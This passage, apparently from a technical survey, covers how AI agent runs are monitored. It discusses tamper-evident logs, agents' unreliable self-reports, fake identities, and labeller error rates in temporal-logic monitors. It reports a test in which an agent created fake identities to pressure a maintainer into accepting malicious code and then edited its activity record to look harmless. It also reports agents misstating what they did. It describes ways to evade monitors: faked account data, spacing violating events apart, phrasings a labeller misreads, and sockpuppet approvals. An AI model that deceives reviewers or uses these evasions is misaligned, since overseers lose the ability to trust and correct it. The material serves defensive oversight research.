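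Hash chains protect records that already exist. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and finding a second text with the same code is infeasible in practice. In a hash-chained log, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, record k)

Changing the second record changes h₂ and all later hashes. But whoever controls the whole log can recompute every hash, so the harness has to regularly send the latest hash, ideally signed, to someone else. It could include the hash in the reports that give its highest record number.

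In the version that Misra and Kshemkalyani describe, every message carries the sender's latest hash, and the receiver includes it in its own chain. Once the Deployer has logged c1, the receipt of the pass, the Tester's harness can't change b1, b2 or b3 without contradicting the Deployer's log. It can still delete b4 and b5, because the failure notice is in transit and nobody else has a hash that covers them. Vector stamps can't reveal the loss of such records either.

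A chain can't show whether a record was true or complete when the harness wrote it. The chain stays consistent even if the harness never records b4 or records a pass that never happened. Misra and Kshemkalyani point out that Byzantine processes in general can produce hashes that match the history they report but not what happened.

Detecting an omission requires a second source. Many harnesses send each model request to another company's servers. If that company keeps the requests, its copy would show that the Deployer's model received the failure notice even if the harness left it out of its own log. If the harness also withheld the notice from the model, the company's copy would not contain it either.

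### Agents' reports on their own work

Even with a perfect harness, an agent's account of its work can be wrong. In Khan's S-Bus experiments, for example, agents often reported using text they had not used.

Comparing an agent's report with the harness's log would catch some errors and omissions. If the log shows that a command failed because a file was missing, and the final report omits this, a person or another model can ask why. This works only if the harness records failed calls.

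A model's written reasoning needs the same caution. The Record, a news site, describes a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a smaller model summarised the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The summariser appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not help with social engineering or account compromise. The institute took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. Such a summary is one model's account of another model's account. The Record also reports that Anthropic's own research has found that written reasoning is often inaccurate.

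### One agent with several identities

Misra and Kshemkalyani assume that a Byzantine process can lie about almost anything but cannot impersonate another process or create new ones. LLM agents with internet access can break this assumption. In the same test, according to a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

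The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that the institute also urged caution in interpreting the incident because the design of its evaluation had encouraged the behaviour. The test therefore shows that a model can do this, but it doesn't measure how often models do it in ordinary use.

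False identities undermine any rule that counts witnesses. If one agent approves a change from three accounts, and the monitor gives each account its own vector entry, the three approvals can look concurrent even though one agent made them in sequence. A rule that requires two reviewers would then accept a change that only one agent approved. Requiring f + 1 confirmations has the same weakness, because it protects against f faulty agents only if each agent counts once.

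Within a closed team, the gateway can identify agents by the connection a request comes from and ignore the names they give themselves. For public websites, the harness can log every account its agent creates or uses, so the monitor can assign all those accounts to one entry. This does not help with agents that other people run. A project that accepts contributions from strangers would need some other proof that two approvals come from different parties.

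Records on public websites may also be editable. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the agent in the institute's test changed the record of its earlier activity to look harmless after its proposed code came under public scrutiny. Anyone investigating such a case needs the website's edit history or a copy saved before the change.

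## Properties that need a judgement of meaning

Even if a record is genuine, complete and assigned to the right agent, someone or something has to decide what it means. The theorems so far, including the one by Bollig, assume that this has been done correctly. That assumption is harmless for "status = passed", which software can check by comparing two values, but it is much bigger for "this message reveals a password", which requires interpreting the message.

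### Conditions that code can check

A condition is code-checkable if a simple program can evaluate it from the record, for example by reading a tool's name, an email's recipient or a version number. Harnesses already extract much of this information when they identify tool calls in the model's output, as in the formal model of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). A judged condition needs a classifier, a language model or a person to interpret text and produce a label, such as "reveals a password: yes".

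Some safety rules have a code-checkable version, but it usually leaves something out:

| Rule | Version that code can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Never reveal a password outside the team | no outgoing message contains a password from the team's password store | passwords that an agent encodes, splits between messages or finds elsewhere |
| Delete data only with approval | a person pressed an approval button for the same file first | whether the person understood the consequences |
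| Pay only genuine suppliers | the payee appeared in an earlier account lookup | false entries in the account, and wrong amounts |
| Do not mislead the reviewer | the report lists every command that failed | misleading wording about everything else |

The last version covers so little of its rule that a monitor would still need a judge.

The code-checkable version can be narrower or broader than the rule, and both kinds are useful. If an outgoing message contains an exact password, there was a leak, so the monitor can raise an alarm. If no message left the team, no message leaked a password, so the monitor can give an all-clear for that channel. A language model is needed only when messages left the team but none contains an exact password.

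### A test on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of code-checkable conditions by replaying recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agents. AgentDojo tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

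A program sorted tool calls into classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "send" in the tools' names. Five rules required approval before deletions, removal of protections, payments, data exports, and changes to devices or settings. The researchers checked the STAC logs against these rules with MonPoly, an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can compare data and measure time, and checked the other logs with their own implementation.

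| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the rules would raise about 41 false alarms for every real one at the AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules to choose runs for human review, not to block actions. Detection was low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe cases involve harmful content, such as misinformation or unsafe advice, which leaves no sign in the tool calls.

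The temporal logic contributed little to these results because of a limitation of the AgentDojo benchmark. The user writes only one message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything later and the rules flag every risky tool. In τ-bench, where users talk with the agent throughout the task, the user gave permission before an action that changed something in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

Four monitors, including one whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged exactly the same 347 attacks on STAC. All four received the same labels, so their agreement shows that they applied the logic correctly, not that the labels were right. The keyword search gave the correct class for 47 of the 54 tool names that the researchers labelled by hand. With other ways of assigning the classes, detection on STAC ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%.

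A rule that used the history flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Code can check this condition easily, but an attacker can also fake it easily. When the researchers planted a line that looked like account data in the text the agent read, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. Trusting only payees returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made stopped all these evasions and left detection and false alarms unchanged.

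### How wrong labels affect verdicts

Some rules are immune to lost or repeated records, but no useful rule about a finite log is immune to wrong labels, an example of what Ferguson and colleagues call corruption. Changing one entry at a time can turn any log into any other of the same length, so if no single change affected the verdict, all logs of that length would get the same one.

Small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose a labeller wrongly finds a password in 0.1% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 harmless messages is

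1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

The monitor also misses some violations of rules that involve several events. If a violation consists of three events and the labeller recognises each independently with 95% probability, the monitor catches the violation with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

Requiring three events in a fixed order gives only limited protection against false alarms. If each of the three conditions has an independent false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, a monitor would find the full sequence in about 32% of harmless runs of 2,000 messages. Requiring all three events within 20 consecutive messages would reduce this to about 0.03%, but an attacker could then avoid detection by spacing the events further apart.

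Errors are often correlated, because a labeller that misreads one build report will probably misread the next one like it. Suppose the 2,000 messages consist of 100 groups of 20 near-copies, and the labeller gives every message in a group the same label. The chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 9.5%, but a run with any false alarms has at least 20. The average number of wrong labels per run is still two.

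Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the chance of recognising all three events is between 85% and 95%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is between 0.1% and 100%. The first range holds only if the 95% is right for the messages in question. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the labeller always misreads can use it for all three events.

In a "since" formula, one wrong label can affect many later verdicts. Suppose an agent may delete old versions only if a person has given permission and has not withdrawn it since. A language model reads the permission from a chat:

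| Message | Correct label | Model's label | Correct value of the rule | Monitor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which versions are we still using?" | neither | neither | false | false |
| "Deleting some might make sense at some point" | neither | permission | false | true |
| "The tests are still running" | neither | neither | false | true |
| "Please don't delete anything" | withdrawal | withdrawal | false | false |

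Because the model got one label wrong, the agent appeared to have permission until the last message reset the formula. If the model wrongly labels 0.1% of messages as giving permission and a clear refusal comes every 200 messages, the monitor's value will be wrong about 9% of the time.

This also happened in the study by Kekatos and colleagues, which used a keyword search to assign labels. An early version of the search treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. These included the tools for inviting users to Slack and removing them, and each of the 595 calls to these tools turned off every rule for the rest of the run. Correcting the search raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

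### Language models as labellers

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe TRAC, a system in which a language model labels each step and a program uses exact logic to apply the temporal rule to the labels. They prove that TRAC's verdicts are sound if the labels are perfect. In practice, six models labelled steps with 77–79% accuracy in a truck-delivery task, 87–99% in a cooking game and 98–99% in a set of science experiments.

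TRAC with a small model as labeller still found violations more reliably than the largest models did when judging the whole log themselves. A separate test on synthetic logs suggests why. When a rule required one event and later another, smaller models became less accurate once the events were about ten steps apart, and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this rule but not always more complex ones. The models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The comparison also assumed the temporal formulas were correct, so it does not measure how often people write the wrong formula.

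All six models were about equally accurate in the truck task, although they ranged from a 7-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps some conditions were ambiguous, or depended on information that the labeller did not receive. If so, a vote among several models would not help much.

The basic version of TRAC never withdraws a violation verdict, so a single wrong label can leave a false verdict in place for the rest of the run. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also offer a version that restarts the rule after each violation, but it can miss real violations. Suppose the rule is "never deploy after a failure". The Tester finds a failure, and the labeller then wrongly labels a status message as a deployment. The monitor raises a false alarm and resets, which clears its record of the failure, so it does not flag the real deployment that follows.

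How a rule is divided into conditions also matters. In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) monitor conversations in which a user seeks harmful help over several turns. They warn that if a condition already states the final judgement, the temporal rule only repeats the classifier's conclusion. They instead use 15 smaller facts, such as whether the user has established a harmful objective and whether the assistant has given procedural detail. All ten of their rules require substantive help from the assistant, so a harmful request alone is not a violation. Smaller facts are easier for a person to check, but a correct verdict then depends on more labels.

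It may be better to let the labeller abstain. *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues) defines a three-valued temporal logic for logs that do not show exactly when values occurred. The same idea could work for uncertain labels. If the model had answered "unknown" for the second message in the chat, the rule's verdict would have stayed "unknown" until the refusal, and the harness could have asked the person. But the other verdicts would be sound only if the model's definite answers were always right.

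### Guarantees with an error rate

The remaining guarantee has two parts. The logic gives the correct verdict for the labels it receives, and a test on examples with known answers shows how often those labels are wrong. The test is needed even if the monitor reports a confidence level. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) attaches a confidence level to each verdict, but that level reflects uncertainty about how the system works, and the method assumes that the basic conditions are exact.

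Alarms are much easier to check than all-clears. TRAC and SpecGuard both report the steps that led to an alarm, so a person can read those few messages and reject the alarm if a label was wrong. An all-clear depends on the labeller having missed nothing, and checking that means reading all 2,000 messages in the run.

One can also limit false alarms for whole runs directly. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for a monitor that scores each step of an agent's run:

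1. Collect runs that are known to be good, and score every step.
2. For each run, note the highest warning score.
3. Set the alarm threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of good runs will ever exceed it.

The steps do not have to be independent, because each run counts only once. The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) good runs. That is 59 runs when α and δ are both 5%, and 299 when α is 1% and δ is still 5%.

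Getting the same 5% limit from a per-message error rate would be harder. For runs of 2,000 messages with independent errors, the rate would have to be below about 0.0026%, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 117,000 harmless messages without an error. The 59 runs contain about as many messages, but testing by run only requires knowing that each run as a whole was good, and errors within a run need not be independent.

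A monitor with a low false-alarm rate is of little use if it misses most failures. To catch more of them, Sadhuka and colleagues use collected runs to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, and set the threshold on that ratio. In a question-answering test with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, this caught 78% of failed runs and raised false alarms on 31% of successful ones. Setting the threshold on the plain scores caught only 36% of failed runs, with false alarms on 12% of successful ones. The failures in this test were wrong answers, not safety violations, and few teams could accept so many false alarms.

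The guarantee applies only to runs that resemble those used to set the threshold. A new model or a new kind of task can invalidate it, and an attacker will look for runs that invalidate it. Sadhuka and colleagues note that one can instead limit the rate of missed failures, which is what an all-clear needs. But this requires enough known violations, and future violations must resemble them.

*SoK* (2026) points out that ordinary past-time temporal logic cannot express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window, because it cannot count. To check that the error rate stays low, the monitor needs a language with numerical operations, and someone has to keep checking a sample of the monitor's labels.

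Known error rates also make it possible to estimate how common violations are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction. If a judge flags a share p of runs, recognises a share s₁ of violations and correctly clears a share s₀ of harmless runs, the estimated share of violations is

(p + s₀ − 1) / (s₀ + s₁ − 1).

For example, if a judge flags 3% of runs, with s₁ at 90% and s₀ at 98%, then about 1.1% of runs contain a violation and about two thirds of the flags are false, but the formula does not identify which flags are false.

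*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can become unstable when few examples are used to measure s₀ and s₁, and biased when those examples differ from the cases the judge later evaluates. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced a measured difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With only 48 checked examples per condition, the uncertainty interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data did not show which condition had the higher rate.
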